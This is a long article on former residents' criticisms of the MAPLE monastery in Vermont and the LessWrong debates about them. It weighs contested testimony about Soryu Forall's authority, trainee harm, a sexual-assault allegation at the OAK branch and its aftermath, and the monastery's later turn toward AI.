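# Former residents' criticism of the MAPLE monastery on LessWrong, and the replies

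## The monastery, its ties to LessWrong and the first complaints, 2020 to 2021

MAPLE, the Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth, is a Buddhist monastery in Lowell, in northern Vermont. It trains people in meditation and leadership so that they can respond to threats to life on Earth. A 2026 Meetup listing names existential risk from AI as the threat its people work on. MAPLE has recruited among readers of LessWrong, an online forum about better reasoning and, increasingly, the dangers of AI. Since 2020, people who visited, trained or lived at the monastery have published critical accounts of it, many on LessWrong. The accounts concern the founder's authority, the pressure on trainees and the mental health of some who left. MAPLE, its residents and some former members have replied. Nearly all the evidence is personal testimony from people who were there in different years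 and saw different parts of the monastery.

Soryu Forall, a Vermonter with an economics degree from Williams College, founded MAPLE and is its Head Teacher and board chair. William & Mary's *Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE)*, a university profile, dates the founding to 2011 but also says Forall created MAPLE in 2008, the year he came home from years of training in Asia. The later date fits better with Voices with Vervaeke's *The Monastic Academy w/ Seishin*, an interview from the pandemic in which the head of the Canadian branch said MAPLE was nine years old. By then there were three centres: MAPLE itself; OAK in California, which was two or three years old; and Willow in Canada, which had opened the year before. CEDAR, an umbrella body led from Vermont, oversaw them. The communities were small, and one resident who moved to MAPLE in May 2020 remembers about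 thirty people living there.

### Why LessWrong readers came

MAPLE appealed to LessWrong's readers partly because of ideas they had already absorbed. The forum grew up around the Sequences, a long series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, the essays carry an implicit promise that there is an art of thinking better, and that whoever learns it can join the small elite that shapes humanity's future. The article calls the promise untrue. But someone who half believes it, and who also thinks AI may end the species, is a natural candidate for a place that offers hard training and a purpose of global importance. MAPLE seeks such people on its application page, asking for applicants who "care deeply about the existential risks facing life on earth", are open to "totally transforming" their lives, and feel "a desperation to achieve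 awakening".

Herschel, a resident from 2019 to 2021, explains MAPLE's theory in *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*. According to the theory, existing incentives in AI development point towards extinction, and escaping them will take unusual virtue. Monasteries have long produced a few people with such virtue, but the surviving traditions are conservative and premodern, so someone should build a monastery that produces saints who can grasp extinction risk. A commenter under the essay thought the plan had never made sense. The commenter argued that people who greatly inspire others almost never started out as pupils in a school for inspiring people, and that a handful of virtuous graduates would still lack fame, power and technical skill. Herschel does not endorse the theory either, and explained it so that critics would argue with the actual reasoning.

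*Three enigmas at the heart of our reasoning*, a LessWrong essay by someone who had spent a year in the monastery, describes a quieter attraction of the place, as somewhere safe to face philosophical doubt. It makes an argument familiar to the forum's readers, that empirical reasoning, mathematics and ethics cannot justify their own starting assumptions, yet people rely on all three every day. The author suspected that unresolved doubt of this kind drains people's confidence in their work. The monastery's rigid schedule was part of what made it safe, in the author's view, because a group that has practised the same simple day many times can keep going while its members are in crisis. The author hoped to build a similar refuge for researchers concerned with the long-term future.

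A 2021 LessWrong post asserted "a significant degree of overlap" between MAPLE and people who had worked at or with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that ran workshops on reasoning for much the same audience as LessWrong. A former CFAR employee disputed this, writing that none of CFAR's past or present leaders had engaged substantially with MAPLE, and that the two organisations had run no joint events, shared no advertising and issued no endorsements. The employee added that at least two former staff members had pushed back against MAPLE's marketing to rationalists and its claims to be an effective charity. The employee acknowledged being out of the loop from about the end of 2018, but someone more involved with CFAR from 2019 onwards agreed with the account.

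A former CFAR employee who had gone on to train at MAPLE said that only two CFAR employees had ever trained there, both after leaving CFAR. Some graduates of CFAR's workshops had trained at MAPLE or OAK, others had visited for a week or so, and both centres had applied for grants from effective altruism funders. The same person conceded that the post's author's intuition was "not entirely off" and that MAPLE gave off "the same smells". The post's author added a link to the correction. On this evidence, the institutional tie looks weak, because the trainees and visitors came as individuals.

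### A month at MAPLE

Apprentices came for a short first stay, often a month, and residents stayed under a longer agreement. Both followed the same timetable, which MAPLE expects them to follow "100%", with exceptions for things like illness or injury. A typical month has three working weeks, on what the monastery calls the Responsibility schedule, and one week of silent retreat. The head of Willow described the retreat as seven days of nothing but silent meditation.

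Developmental Spaces' *Monastic Academy* reproduces MAPLE's own description of a working day. Chanting and meditation begin at 4:40 in the morning. An hour of exercise and a silent breakfast follow, then work or intensive practice until lunch, chores, a few hours of free time, and another block of work or practice. Meditation resumes at seven and the last chanting ends at around nine. Trainees keep this schedule six days a week, all year. It leaves about seven hours and forty minutes a night for washing and sleep. The resident who arrived in 2020 later put actual sleep at about six hours on working days and roughly five on retreat. Herschel counts sleep deprivation among the standard techniques of monasteries East and West, along with intensive indoctrination and heavy demands from peers and an abbot.

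Stewards, the current name for people on the service programme, mostly cook, clean, chop wood and clear trails. Longer-term residents also help to run the organisation. In its FAQ, as William & Mary quote it, MAPLE calls the culture "part growing non-profit and part startup". A resident might work on a marketing campaign one day and design a teaching programme the next. Trainees pay no fee, and the former resident describes the work as largely unpaid. Fundraising counts as leadership training, and MAPLE warns applicants that it may include asking their friends and family for donations. Residents get two vegan meals a day, four days off a month and twenty days of holiday a year.

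The training centres on the private interview, a one-to-one meeting in which the student reports on meditation practice and the Head Teacher gives instruction. Such interviews are ordinary in Zen, but they can be rough. *Three enigmas at the heart of our reasoning*, which is admiring of the monastery, describes "howls of despair" coming from the interview room and counts the freedom to howl in its favour. Some residents also go on solitary retreat for one to three months, during which they speak only to the Head Teacher. His guidance extends beyond meditation, and MAPLE tells applicants to expect "general feedback and direction" on how to live.

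The same page lists people for whom the programme may be wrong: those at a vulnerable time in their mental or physical health, those with "triggers around authority and hierarchy", and those who struggle to assert their own needs. The warning is fair, but it depends on applicants judging themselves correctly and on someone at the monastery doing the same.

### Forall's standing as a teacher

Because so much depends on one teacher, people on LessWrong have asked who vouches for him. Forall entered a Japanese Zen monastery as a teenager and trained for several years under Shodo Harada, a Rinzai master, who ordained him in 1998. Secular Buddhism's *Episode 227 :: Soryu Forall :: Center for Mindful Learning* also lists two monasteries in India, one in China, Lakota ceremonies and a close collaboration with Shinzen Young, an American meditation teacher.

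Forall does not have dharma transmission, according to several commenters under *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*. Transmission is a Zen teacher's formal recognition that a student may carry on the lineage, which tradition traces back to the Buddha. Ordination is a much lower bar, and the difference confused at least one reader of Forall's biography. A Zen practitioner in the thread described the steps in the Soto school. A student first accepts the precepts and receives a name and robes, may then become a priest, may later gain authority to give the precepts to others, and only at the last step receives full transmission, with the right to name heirs. The Rinzai school has its own final seal, which a teacher grants after the student has worked through the full course of koans, the paradoxical questions that students meditate on. The practitioner was sure that Forall had taken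 the first step but unsure how much further he had gone. As Herschel understood it, Young had given Forall permission to teach.

The practical issue is supervision. The practitioner, who had limited permission to teach, said that a supervising teacher could revoke it at any time. Transmission also means that one established teacher has judged another to be a peer, so students have something besides the teacher's charisma to go on when a retreat seems to be going badly. Forall leads by what the practitioner called charismatic authority, meaning that people follow him because they choose to. Herschel thought this hardly mattered, since many Western teachers work without transmission and each has to prove reliable anyway. The practitioner granted that teachers with transmission have also done wrong. Both points are fair, but a trainee with a grievance against Forall could not appeal to a superior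 in his lineage, and Forall chairs the board that would hear the complaint.

### A visitor's complaint, 2020

The public criticism begins with a short blog post from April 2020, Aceso Under Glass' *Me and Monastic Academy*. Its author was a visitor who had attended one retreat about eighteen months earlier, and she does not say how long she stayed. She knew that the retreat would leave people slightly short of sleep and food, and she needed more sleep and more specific food than most people. She raised this beforehand with the monastery's "care person", who assured her that the system was flexible enough.

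She was tired, badly fed and very cold, and nobody had warned her about the cold. She found the experience miserable in a way that blocked any emotional or intellectual progress. When she complained, the staff changed some things, which made it tolerable. She enjoyed the circling, a group practice in which people tell one another how the conversation is affecting them.

Her main criticism was that MAPLE deliberately gave people jobs they were bad at, to help them grow, while expecting everyone else to treat them as competent. Retreatants were supposed to respect and obey people because of their position, and questioning plans was considered bad form. She could have accepted a novice in charge of her welfare, or an order to trust whoever was in charge, but not both. The post is limited evidence about MAPLE, as she acknowledged. She knew of nobody else who had felt as she did, and she said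 things might have changed since. Forall was away at the time, so the post contains nothing about his conduct. It does document a screening failure in which the applicant had disclosed the problem in advance.

She had started composing the post before she left the monastery, but held back after a monk who had stood up for her said he was afraid she would write something angry. She followed the account with a second post, on LessWrong, about how people receive negative information. Her examples of facts heard as attacks included a man whose girlfriend took his hot sauce as an insult to her cooking, and a martial arts studio where doing her own warm-ups beside the class counted as an insult to the instructor.

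MAPLE was her last example. A friend with a stake in the meditation world had argued, over some ten hours, that fairness required her to contact the head of the monastery directly, offer him the text in advance and publish his response, because the first readers would miss a later reply. She had already warned her contact, who had told the head. She tentatively agreed to do more, but changed her mind after thinking about it for a day. She reasoned that MAPLE would never attach her criticism to its own promotional material, so only she would be obliged to include the other side's view, and that a rule that made only bad reviews harder to publish would lead to mostly good ones. She offered instead to append whatever MAPLE wanted to her account if MAPLE linked to it somewhere findable on its website. The friend came round to the idea that MAPLE should collect and publish feedback, including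 criticism.

Commenters were less sure that the friend's rule favoured MAPLE in particular. One pointed out that, if people applied it consistently, it would favour anyone accused of something, and that it also reduces conflict. Another suggested that a third party check the facts, which would separate accuracy from the question of who deserves the last word. Most of the discussion had little to do with the monastery.

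### The comments of 2021

In 2021 the writer Aella also published a post about MAPLE. Herschel remembers it as a tentative "maybe this is bad?" and recalls a follow-up a month later in which Aella decided MAPLE was probably fine.

A much more serious charge appeared in a comment on *Three enigmas at the heart of our reasoning*. The essay had recommended facing deep doubt in a place that "demonstrably will take care of us" during a crisis. A commenter using the name HS2021 called this "laughable at best" as a description of MAPLE, and cited over a dozen testimonies from residents and apprentices who had left "in traumatic states" in the previous two or three years. The commenter wrote that the monastery had not cared for them or even checked whether they were all right.

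One user asked whether HS2021 had personally spoken to more than twelve people, and whether each had described the experience as strongly negative or as negative overall. HS2021's reply was more qualified than the original claim. HS2021 belonged to a small group of former residents and apprentices who had been interviewing others. The group had fifteen accounts of partly or strongly negative experiences, twelve of them from the previous two or three years. HS2021 had heard six directly, and other members had conducted the remaining interviews. People described panic attacks, mania, psychosis, flashbacks and difficulty readjusting to ordinary life. Some also reported benefits from the meditation and the training. HS2021 added that others had bad experiences but did not want to be interviewed.

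The essay's author did not deny that people had left "feeling very hurt", but reported feeling safer at the monastery than ever before. The author thought that pushing through pain helps in some cases and harms in others, and asked whether a remark about people who write "about enigmas without getting anywhere" was a personal attack. Another user wanted to keep the school's problems separate from the philosophy, but conceded that they were relevant to the essay's proposal for safe places.

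As HS2021 argued, fifteen accounts is a lot for a monastery that housed about thirty people at a time. The count doesn't give a rate of harm, because apprentices came and went, and a group of former members looking into problems will tend to hear from people who had them. But it makes the 2020 visitor's suspicion that she might be alone hard to believe, even though these people reported far graver things than cold and hunger.

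The group had already tried to start a conversation with MAPLE's leadership and had asked for outside mediation in which the organisation would hear from current and former trainees. By the time of the exchange, its members were considering what else they could do to protect people still in training. In December the same account posted a link to an open letter to the monastery.

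## The open letter of December 2021 and the replies to it

The link led to Shekinah Alegra's *An Open Letter to the Monastic Academy and community members*. Alegra had been an apprentice at OAK, the California branch, in late 2020. She had never trained at MAPLE itself or spoken to Forall. She accused OAK's executive director of sexually assaulting her that November, but most of the letter is about how the organisation responded and how it trains people. She wrote that the response did her far more harm than the incident.

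She described the incident most fully in a 2022 follow-up, *Why I Define My Experience At the Monastic Academy As Sexual Assault*. She and the director had grown close after she turned to him for support at a difficult moment. She says they had kissed, then agreed to stop all romantic and sexual contact, in keeping with the monastery's rules. Less than a day later, by her account, he initiated sex without warning and without her consent, and it happened too fast for her to respond. She points out that he ran the branch where she was an apprentice, and that they had both just spent a week meditating ten or more hours a day.

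Her wider criticism began with informed consent. She wrote that the organisation asked trainees to sign away liability without telling them the specific risks. People with little experience of running non-profits held senior posts while going through intense psychological training themselves, under a teacher they idolised. The board consisted mainly of Forall's current and former students, with Forall as its president. She had heard twenty or more other reports of negligence or abuse, most of them psychological or spiritual, from other people, few of whom had spoken publicly.

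Alegra wanted an outside investigator to examine every report of harm, including reports about Forall's treatment of students. She wanted Forall to step down from teaching and the board during the investigation. She argued that an investigation would clear him if there was no pattern of abuse, so he had no reason to refuse one. She also asked for an outside review of the board, the programme and its risks, and wanted different people to hold key posts such as executive director and care director.

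In 2022 she added what she would want from the director and the organisation: money for her recovery and lost wages, an acknowledgement of the harm, a restorative process and education about consent. She did not want to destroy the life of a man she had loved. In the comments on *Part 1 why I define my experience as sexual assault*, another copy of the follow-up, she said she was not opposed to legal action but had to weigh what a trial might do to her and others.

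### Two accounts of the aftermath

The director did not answer in public until May 2022, by which time he was a resident at MAPLE. In *Gracefully correcting uncalibrated shame*, a LessWrong post, he admitted breaking his monastic agreements by becoming involved with Alegra, but denied both the assault and the cover-up. He wrote that he had gone over the event with the people he most trusted to hold him to account, and had concluded that sexual assault was "a completely inappropriate way to describe it". He also wrote that Alegra had left out some very significant facts, but he would not say what they were because he did not want to turn a past romance into a public fight. He therefore denied her detailed accusation about consent without giving details of his own, and nobody else has reported seeing what happened.

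Alegra says that in the following weeks nobody in the organisation asked her what had happened. Leaders met without her, and a woman she describes as Forall's girlfriend, whom he had sent to sort things out, only briefly acknowledged her. The director's post lists the people Forall informed but doesn't mention anyone interviewing her. When a reader of the open letter said that two and a half weeks without getting her side seemed pretty bad, a resident replied, "I straightforwardly agree." Alegra also says that Forall ignored her requests for a conversation throughout 2021, and that leaders would enter mediation only if she removed all public criticism.

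Alegra and the director disagree most sharply about a statement they both signed. Alegra says the director told her that Forall had asked him to write a letter saying their relationship was loving and consensual, because the board feared she might sue or speak out. By her account, she hesitated, he raised it several more times, and finally someone told her that she and the director would sign it in front of the whole community. She says she felt pressured by him, other leaders and the community. She also says that he had pledged $200,000 to the organisation, and that his contacts mattered to a $300,000 grant it hoped to win.

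The director says that Forall asked the two of them, in a phone call with him, to clarify their relationship status and whether they meant to stay. He explained that a community that has renounced romance cannot leave a breach ambiguous, or everyone will wonder whether the rules still apply. He remembers telling Alegra that she was under no obligation, drafting the text and asking whether she wanted changes, and her answering that it was fine. He thought there was little room for leverage over her, because she was not an employee and was about to go home.

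A resident in Vermont gave a third version, in which CEDAR's leaders wanted to make sure the relationship was consensual and intended no pressure. The resident did not know how OAK had passed on the request. Even in this version, the leaders left it to the man whose conduct was in question to get that assurance. Alegra knew what Forall had asked for only through the director, who now describes the request differently, so her claim that Forall dictated the contents is second-hand.

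Alegra says that the organisation then sent her away with 24 hours' notice while the director resumed his post. The director says that her month had ended, and that emails from before her visit state the dates clearly. Both could be partly right, since leaders could have given a day's notice to someone whose stay was nearly over. He says he stepped down informally the day after telling the community, resumed his post because the board had not had time to decide, and stepped down permanently about a week later when the board agreed that he should. A resident gave the same explanation for his return. This account is hard to reconcile with Alegra's, in which he returned to power after the statement, which she dates to a couple of weeks after the incident.

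The director disputes the charge of a cover-up, saying that Forall told the internal leaders and the board the next day, the whole community within about a week, and outside donors within about two weeks. The next month, Forall wrote about the episode in the quarterly report, which was published on the website and mailed to supporters. A commenter who found the report objected that it called both people trainees and referred only to a "position of leadership", though one of them had been executive director.

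The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by a cover-up. The director means hiding that a sexual relationship had broken the rules, and according to his evidence Forall quickly told many people about that. Alegra means that the organisation obtained a statement of consent and got rid of her without finding out whether she had consented. Telling donors about a consensual relationship that broke the rules does not answer that charge. But it isn't clear that the leaders suspected anything worse, and Alegra said she could not tell how far they had been hiding what they believed was a consensual affair. She says she emailed her grievances to the organisation in May 2021, so she accused MAPLE of lying when it said publicly that it had not known of the allegations.

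The relationship continued after OAK, and the director implied that its end motivated the open letter. He wrote that they were together for much of 2021, that he ended it after she slept with someone else in breach of their agreements, and that the letter followed soon afterwards. *Why I Define My Experience At the Monastic Academy As Sexual Assault* gives different dates. Alegra says that the relationship lasted from mid-February to mid-August, and that they had not spoken for months when she published. She also says she told him in January 2021 that she meant to go public, and that he responded with threats, saying he could afford a good defence. The next month, she says, he apologised for not having sought her consent. If he did, he once accepted much of what he now denies, but the conversation was private and only she has reported it.

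### What MAPLE admitted and promised

MAPLE replied to the open letter with a Q&A called Response to Community Concerns, which said MAPLE expected people to take "personal agency for their mental and emotional well-being". Alegra thought this was unreasonable when neither the Q&A nor the website stated the specific risks. She called the Q&A appalling and said there was a big difference between clarifying claims and denying them.

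In the comments, one resident conceded that MAPLE and OAK had "messed up in some big ways". The resident called it a major lapse that OAK had sent Alegra an apprenticeship agreement without the clause against romantic or sexual contact with other trainees. The organisation had since corrected the form, and its leaders did not blame her for breaking a rule she had not received. Alegra found it odd to be forgiven for something she had not chosen. Before she arrived, she had reported trouble opening the documents, and staff had promised to go through them with her at OAK but never did. The resident admitted that MAPLE still lacked robust systems for making its branches follow the same procedures.

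According to the same resident, none of the leaders involved at OAK still held power. The teacher had left, the acting director was no longer in the programme, and the executive director had spent most of 2021 away before returning to MAPLE as a trainee who looked after IT. Alegra understood that the acting director had spent much of the year recruiting on the organisation's tour. OAK had been more or less closed for about a year, though another resident had spent a month at an experimental version of it. The plan was to reopen it in 2022 as a group house with no real teacher and much more oversight from CEDAR.

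The other resident, who had been at MAPLE for a year and stressed that this was a personal view, listed further reforms, including a formal training programme for teachers, a standard way to measure what trainees learn, software for feedback from any centre, and clearer descriptions for applicants. Willow had tried three months with almost no hierarchy. The resident thought informed consent was already fairly good in Vermont, where staff explain a retreat the day before and give people another chance to leave. The head teacher, the executive director and the holder of a third post, the "love role", supposedly checked one another's power, though the board could be more active. Many of these measures were new, and the resident warned that MAPLE might change or drop them. Alegra most wanted to change Forall's authority over the main monastery, which none of the measures limited.

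MAPLE also promised an internal investigation, but not the kind she had requested. It would collect surveys and stories from former trainees. It would not examine OAK, which the first resident considered dealt with, and the organisation was "still seeking sane ways" to handle the assault allegation separately. A board member would oversee the work, though others would do much of it. Alegra objected that the board member was the mother of OAK's former teacher, one of the four men whose conduct the letter criticised, and had recently joined the board after she and her husband invested heavily in MAPLE's village. The resident did not answer the objection in the thread. Alegra also predicted that few people who had been harmed would feel safe talking to an investigator with such ties. An internal review went ahead in January 2022.

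### Readers ask for detail

The first version of the letter said little about the incident itself. One reader complained that "a consent issue" could mean anything from an unrequested kiss between people in love to rape, and that Alegra had given her judgements of the training without the facts behind them. The reader cited as a model a former member's very detailed account of Leverage, another organisation discussed on LessWrong. That account had made it possible to talk usefully about the harm there.

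Alegra answered that LessWrong was not her main audience. She said she had written for former trainees who felt alone and would know what she meant, and that nobody was entitled to more of the story than she wished to tell. She also said that a thirty-page account, including ten pages of step-by-step narrative, was going to the board. But she later added detail to the public letter.

After that, the reader said the new version clearly showed that MAPLE had serious problems. The reader cited the seriousness of the assault, the failure to hear Alegra's side, trainees who felt they lacked the means to leave, and a code of conduct that people had to sign only after they arrived. The reader urged MAPLE to publish every version of the code online, with dates. Someone who had backed the original request for detail now found the behaviour she described indefensible.

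Another reader had been willing to defend MAPLE as an intense monastery that outsiders misunderstood, but called the letter clear evidence that Forall might not be skilled enough for what he was doing. After receiving private messages about additional context, the reader asked for an account from several parties. Alegra said she would welcome one with a neutral mediator.

A defender of MAPLE objected that Alegra had never been to Vermont or talked to Forall, and so had first-hand knowledge only of OAK. The reader who had asked for detail replied by citing a recorded talk in which Forall argued that an organisation led by a guru is ethically superior to a joint-stock company, because nobody is really responsible for what a company does. By that standard, the reader said, Forall was more responsible for OAK than a chief executive would be for a similar failure. The defender countered that everyone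 who could have changed the outcome was responsible, and that Forall deserved a significant share of the blame but people closer to the events deserved much of the rest. The reader answered by comparing Forall to a party host, who has a special duty to keep the party warm even when every guest can reach the thermostat.

Alegra agreed that others had to answer for their part, but said that Forall had given the instructions. Whether he did seems to me the more important issue. If he did, he is responsible on either definition. Even if he did not, he is still the leader of an organisation that never asked for her account.

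### The reception of the denial

The director's post got a mixed reception. One commenter was sympathetic at first, but after reading Alegra's letter called the post "at least a little disingenuous". The commenter saw a pattern of leader worship and thought the director's lack of compassion for Alegra showed that he had not learned from the episode. The director replied that he had stepped down at once, and that someone who makes a mistake should stay and face the consequences.

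Much of the argument was about why the director had not linked to Alegra's letter. He explained that the letter and a Reddit discussion of it were so emotionally charged that it was "very hard to read them and stay sane". A second commenter pointed out that a man with something to hide would also leave out the link. When the director added that readers did not need the letter to follow his post, the commenter objected that this was a different reason. The commenter also said that the director answered side points courteously but left the main ones unanswered, so a casual reader might think he had dealt with those too. The director conceded that he had misread the criticism.

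After rereading everything, this commenter concluded that Alegra's account was true, that what she described was rape and that the organisation had tried to cover it up. The director denied it and doubted that even Alegra accused him of rape. She had written that the incident met the federal definition of rape, though she was unsure whether it met California's and generally preferred the term sexual assault.

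After showing the director the draft, a friend of Alegra's compared the two accounts and noted that the director never said he had received her consent. The friend had picked her up from the station when she came home and remembered her as very distressed, even more by how the leaders had treated her than by the director. This supports her claim that she was unhappy about it from the start, but the friend had not witnessed the events and no longer remembered her exact words.

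Another commenter, who knew several people at MAPLE, supposed that Forall had only asked for a formal account and that his mistake was trusting the director to involve her properly. In that commenter's experience, MAPLE's leaders would not encourage anyone to sign something untrue. Someone replied that Forall would have had to talk to her to know whether the statement was true.

Alegra also objected to the director's choice of advisers. The director had credited Forall with being "shockingly clear" in separating real mistakes from false accusations. Alegra wrote that Forall had himself been accused of directing the cover-up, and that neither he nor the other spiritual guides had any expertise in sexual violence. The director was asked in the comments under *Gracefully correcting uncalibrated shame* whether Forall had encouraged him to write it, and he said no.

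One reader saw nothing wrong in his conduct, but thought that Alegra, who had never been on a retreat, was badly unprepared for the training. The director said the retreat had lasted seven days of her month, and that the organisation had since made the more intense parts harder to enter. The visitor who had complained about MAPLE in 2020 described her stay as a much milder case of the same problem. A resident replied that she had not been on a retreat at all. The visitor agreed that it was not a formal retreat, but said visitors had followed the residents' schedule until they complained.

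### The waiver

In the 2021 discussion, Alegra had also said that after she hurt her face during training, someone gave her what they called an injury waiver as she was running to catch her train home. She regretted not reading it closely.

In July 2026 the resident who had moved to MAPLE in May 2020 disclosed how that came about, in a long letter mostly about the monastery itself. He had flown from Vermont to OAK with a small team to manage the situation. He had been told that the encounter was consensual and that Alegra was unstable, and his job was to keep her settled until her month was over. He and two others drafted a five-page waiver from a text they had found online. He says that OAK's leaders guided them, and that Forall did too, by phone.

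It was his job to get her signature because she trusted him. The plan was to ask when she was in a good mood, and he carried the waiver in his back pocket for two days. On her last evening he drove her and the director to a viewpoint and left them alone for about twenty minutes. Shortly before they had to leave for the train, he walked up and playfully presented a "Don't Sue Us document". She joked about it and signed it without reading it. A few weeks later someone stole the only copy from his car.

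The waiver was separate from the statement about consent, which she had signed before he arrived, so he cannot settle the dispute over that statement. But he witnessed the waiver first-hand, and his account of it counts against him. He also says that Forall was in contact with the people managing her departure, though this does not show that Forall knew of any assault. The former resident now says that what he did was harmful even by the beliefs he held then. He read Alegra's follow-up only in June 2026, towards the end of a private mediation between them, and says that he believes her.

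## Internal reports, departures and a former resident's mixed verdict, 2022 to 2025

After the open letter, MAPLE had promised a review, which began in January 2022. Most of the evidence about the review and the next two years inside the monastery comes from Kyle Hubbard's July 2026 letter, *The high control dynamics at MAPLE*. Hubbard, the resident who had moved to MAPLE in May 2020 and later got Alegra to sign the waiver, lived there until September 2023. He saw much of this himself, but he was a committed critic by the time he wrote the letter.

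### The review of January 2022

By Hubbard's account, Forall said he wanted to respond responsibly and asked a resident with training as a therapist to interview former trainees. MAPLE had announced that a board member would oversee the work, but the letter does not mention her. The resident spoke to eleven alumni, who described powerful retreats, deep practice and a close community. They also described severe distress from the teaching about societal collapse and extinction, extreme volatility in Forall, and punishing pressure that led to panic attacks and hospital visits. Leaders habitually treated students' complaints as psychological projections.

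The review proposed moderate reforms: channels for sincere feedback, exit interviews and a board to hold leaders accountable. The reviewer sent it to Forall before the interviews were complete, asked how to proceed and wanted to take part in any discussion that followed. Forall never replied. Months later he mentioned the review to the community in passing, said it "lacked clarity" and changed the subject, and the work went no further.

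The letter is the only source for the findings and for Forall's reaction. Hubbard was living at MAPLE when Forall made the remark, but he presumably learned of the unanswered message from the reviewer. Eleven interviews cannot show how common the harms were. But Forall had chosen the reviewer himself, so the findings are harder to dismiss than a report by people who already opposed him.

The board also heard from Forall's defenders. In the first retreat after the open letter, Forall threatened to leave if residents could not receive his true teachings. Hours after the retreat ended, Hubbard emailed the board to praise a teaching style that others had called aggressive. Around then, Forall had told residents that they could show support for their teacher by speaking up publicly. Hubbard now regrets the email, though he still says that Forall helped many people. His account is a reason to treat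 residents' praise from those months with caution.

### The break with Shinzen Young

At about the same time, Shinzen Young, who had helped found MAPLE and ordained most of its lay members, tried to set limits on Forall. Hubbard remembers two. Forall was to talk to trainees less often about societal collapse and climate or nuclear catastrophe, and to stop giving them demanding professional jobs as part of their unpaid training. According to the letter, after the call Forall gathered the whole community and paced back and forth, deriding Young's integrity and "Materialist Humanist" worldview. All formal affiliation between Young and MAPLE then ended.

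Another person at the meeting remembers it quite differently. In a comment on *The high control dynamics at MAPLE*, they wrote that Forall had welcomed Young's three recommendations as refreshingly concrete, read them out word for word and asked everyone to consider them carefully. The community then adopted some changes, though not everything Young wanted. The commenter added that MAPLE had invited Young to run the next lay ordination, but Young declined.

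Hubbard answered that Forall's invitation to consider the points had been largely rhetorical, since Forall's tone made his view obvious. He said the executive director and the head of care had met Forall the next morning and pressed him to get professional help, which Forall refused. Hubbard also objected to the word "recommendations", because he understood them as conditions of Young's support. He could not recall the third condition, and he asked which changes MAPLE had made.

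Both men agree that Young asked for specific changes and that MAPLE did not make all of them. They disagree about how Forall behaved, and the commenter mentioned a recording that might settle that question. Young's refusal to lead the ordination counts against the idea that Forall simply cut him off, but Young might well have refused because his conditions had not been met. Herschel, writing in 2025, was not aware that Young had ever withdrawn Forall's permission to teach.

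### The 2023 report and the turn to AI

In 2023 the board received a much longer complaint of roughly 50 pages. The letter attributes it to a former resident in one place and to a group of former members in another. The complaint contained testimony from more than a dozen people, including former leaders and two of MAPLE's cofounders. Two board members resigned, and two former students loyal to Forall replaced them. Hubbard says Forall never told the community that the complaint existed but regularly attacked its author, whom he called "malevolent".

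Hubbard is the only source for all of this. He presents the resignations as a result of the report but doesn't give the two members' reasons. If he is right about the cause, the report reduced opposition on the board to Forall, who chaired it.

That spring Forall changed MAPLE's curriculum, mission and strategy. The monastery would focus on artificial intelligence, particularly on creating a superintelligent AI that would "turn the world into a monastery" and liberate all beings. He also announced more surveillance of residents, for their own benefit. According to the letter, he decided this suddenly and alone, and several residents and leaders objected to the process and to the ethics of the plan. The leadership responded with a two-hour evening exercise in which residents wandered the grounds or sat in silence and felt their feelings about the change. In a talk, Forall told residents that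 their job was to execute, and that he would want their ideas once they were on the board. He compared them to workers at McDonald's, who don't get to ask whether it should be a restaurant.

Outside sources support the claim that the monastery changed direction, but not Hubbard's account of how Forall imposed the change. *États-Unis. Le moine qui attend un "dieu de l'IA"* (Lowrey, 2023), a French reprint of an Atlantic article, described Forall as alarmed by AI and hoping to alter its course by creating an "enlightened AI". According to its summary, many experts listened to him and attended retreats in Vermont. In *Cyborgregores & Artificial Wisdom*, a podcast interview from The Soul of AI, Forall discussed an "Artificial Wisdom" system that would temper and direct other AI. Developmental Spaces describes the whole monastery as a community exploring "the intersection of AI and wisdom".

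### The departures of September 2023

Hubbard left in September 2023 with a group that included the executive director. Near the beginning of the letter he says that he left with seven other people, but later he says that seven left in total, including himself. Either figure is at least a fifth of the community's thirty to thirty-five people. Hubbard heard Forall's first talk to the community about the departures, and remembers him describing those who were leaving as servants of the god of Humanism who lacked integrity and ambition.

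MAPLE's published tales give a much lower number. Hubbard says residents write these short stories about Forall's teaching and Forall edits them. In one from June 2024, the narrator mentions that many people have left. Forall replies that only one or two have, and the narrator realises he is right. A tale from that November repeats the exchange, but this time one or two had left "due to these events". It is unclear from the quoted passages which events these were, so Forall may have been counting only some of the departures. But Hubbard says that someone who was still at MAPLE a year later seemed to have forgotten that seven people had decided to leave together, and asked him to recite their names.

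In 2025, a former director of admissions independently supported the claim that several people left around then, writing that he and many close friends had left a little over two years earlier. He said he left over ideological differences, partly about how little he thought MAPLE understood its trainees' psychology.

### Herschel's case for judging MAPLE by its own aims

Herschel, who had been a resident until 2021, came back for six months in 2022 as a "villager" and then worked for MAPLE remotely throughout 2023, so he knew its final turn towards AI mostly from a distance. His 2025 post, *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, gives a mixed verdict. He had put off writing it because he did not want to smear friends and expected readers to use any nuanced account as ammunition. The former members he had talked to were angry, confused or, in some cases, newly traumatised, but mostly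 they told him it was complicated.

Herschel begins his argument with the history of monasteries, where he considers harsh methods normal, though not the main techniques. He says something about monasticism must work, because people seem to have invented it independently at least three times, with robes, chanting and vows of poverty. He adds that outsiders can recognise the virtue of its saints, even from another culture and another century.

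One commenter replied that people have also invented extractive and oppressive institutions hundreds of times, and that these work for the elites who run them and have also produced a few Renaissance princes. The commenter suspected that religion creates both the monasteries and the standards by which people call monks virtuous, which would make the monks' good reputation poor evidence of their virtue. The long survival of monasteries doesn't show that their harsh practices produce virtue. Herschel said that these practices are not the main techniques, so a gentler monastery might do as well.

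He thinks the AI race will most likely end in human extinction, and that under such steep trade-offs people should be more willing to accept some harm, especially modest harm. He says that special forces soldiers are traumatised by their work, and that no reasonable person calls that unacceptable under all circumstances.

Herschel complains that other critics judge MAPLE by "secular liberal scientism" instead of engaging with it on its own terms, though he admits that he has not really done so either. A reader who had watched some of Forall's talks and found them philosophically poor asked whether that judgment was an example of the same failing. The reader said Forall had called secular humanism the religion that rules the world, but had described it in a way no humanist would recognise and had shown no curiosity about how such a senseless creed had become so powerful. Herschel replied that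 this was a fair criticism and that he was also displeased with Forall as a philosopher. He had meant that critics should address MAPLE's underlying values, such as the beliefs that awakening is worth more than almost any material wealth and that killing animals is an extreme moral injury, both of which he disagrees with.

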